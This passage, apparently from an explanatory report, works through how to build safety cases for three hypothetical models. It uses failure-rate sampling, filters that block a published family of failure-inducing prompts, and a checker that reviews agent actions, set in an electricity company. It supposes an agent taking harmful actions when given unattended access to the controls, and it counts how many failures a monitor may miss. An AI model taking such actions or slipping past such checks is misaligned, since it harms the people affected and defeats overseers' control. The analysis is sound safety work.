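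The table also shows how many failures a separate checker could miss if it reviewed every response or action before it took effect.

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot: failures per day (limit 200) | 10 | 200,000 | 10,000 |
| Chatbot: failures the checker may miss | all | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 50 |
| Agent: chance of a failure within a year (limit 1%) | 31% | practically 100% | practically 100% |
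| Agent: failures the checker may miss | 1 in 36 | 1 in 730,000 | 1 in 36,000 |

Model A is good enough for use as a chatbot, but the developer has to show this without knowing the true failure rate. Even if 15,000 random draws produced no failures, there could still be 2,000 failures a day. Supporting the limit of 200 a day takes 150,000 draws without a failure, and A has an 86% chance of producing that result. If somebody then published A's bad context and 1,000 people a day tried it, failures would exceed the limit, so the developer should watch for shared prompts and block this one. Release is reasonable with failures this mild, but if the failure were help with a weapon, even one published prompt that elicited it would be unacceptable.

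Model C would fail about 15 times in the first 15,000 draws. A map could show that the failures belong to one family, which the developer could then block with a filter. The filter would have to catch at least 98% of the conversations in that family to meet the limit. In practice it would have to catch more, because a system that only just met the limit would have a 5% chance of getting through 150,000 fresh draws without a failure. With a good filter and no failures in the second sample, the developer could release C too.

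Model B has the lowest worst case of the three and is the least suitable chatbot. It would fail about 300 times in 15,000 draws, and the failures have nothing in common, so the developer couldn't block them as a family of prompts. The developer would have to retrain the model or check every answer with a system that missed at most one in 1,000 bad answers.

For the agent, sampling alone can't support the claim for any of the models. Showing a rate of 1 in 36 million takes about 109 million clean tasks, or 300 years of the agent's work. The safety case has to combine a weaker claim about the model's failure rate with a claim about how often the checker misses failures. If 150,000 clean draws limit A's failure rate to 1 in 50,000, the checker may miss at most about 1 failure in 730. To show that, the developer could stage about 2,200 harmful actions, and the checker would have to stop every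 one.

This argument assumes that the staged actions resemble the real failure, and that A's bad context is as rare at the electricity company as in the chatbot. Both assumptions may be false. If that context is unattended access to the controls, the agent could encounter it every night. The developer should therefore assume that A has already encountered it, and ask how much damage could get past the checker. On that basis, the developer might let A perform a short list of reversible tasks and require a person to approve anything else. C could have the same arrangement if its family lay outside the list and nobody could introduce it through planted text. B would attempt about 20 harmful actions a day whatever was on the list, so it should have no access.
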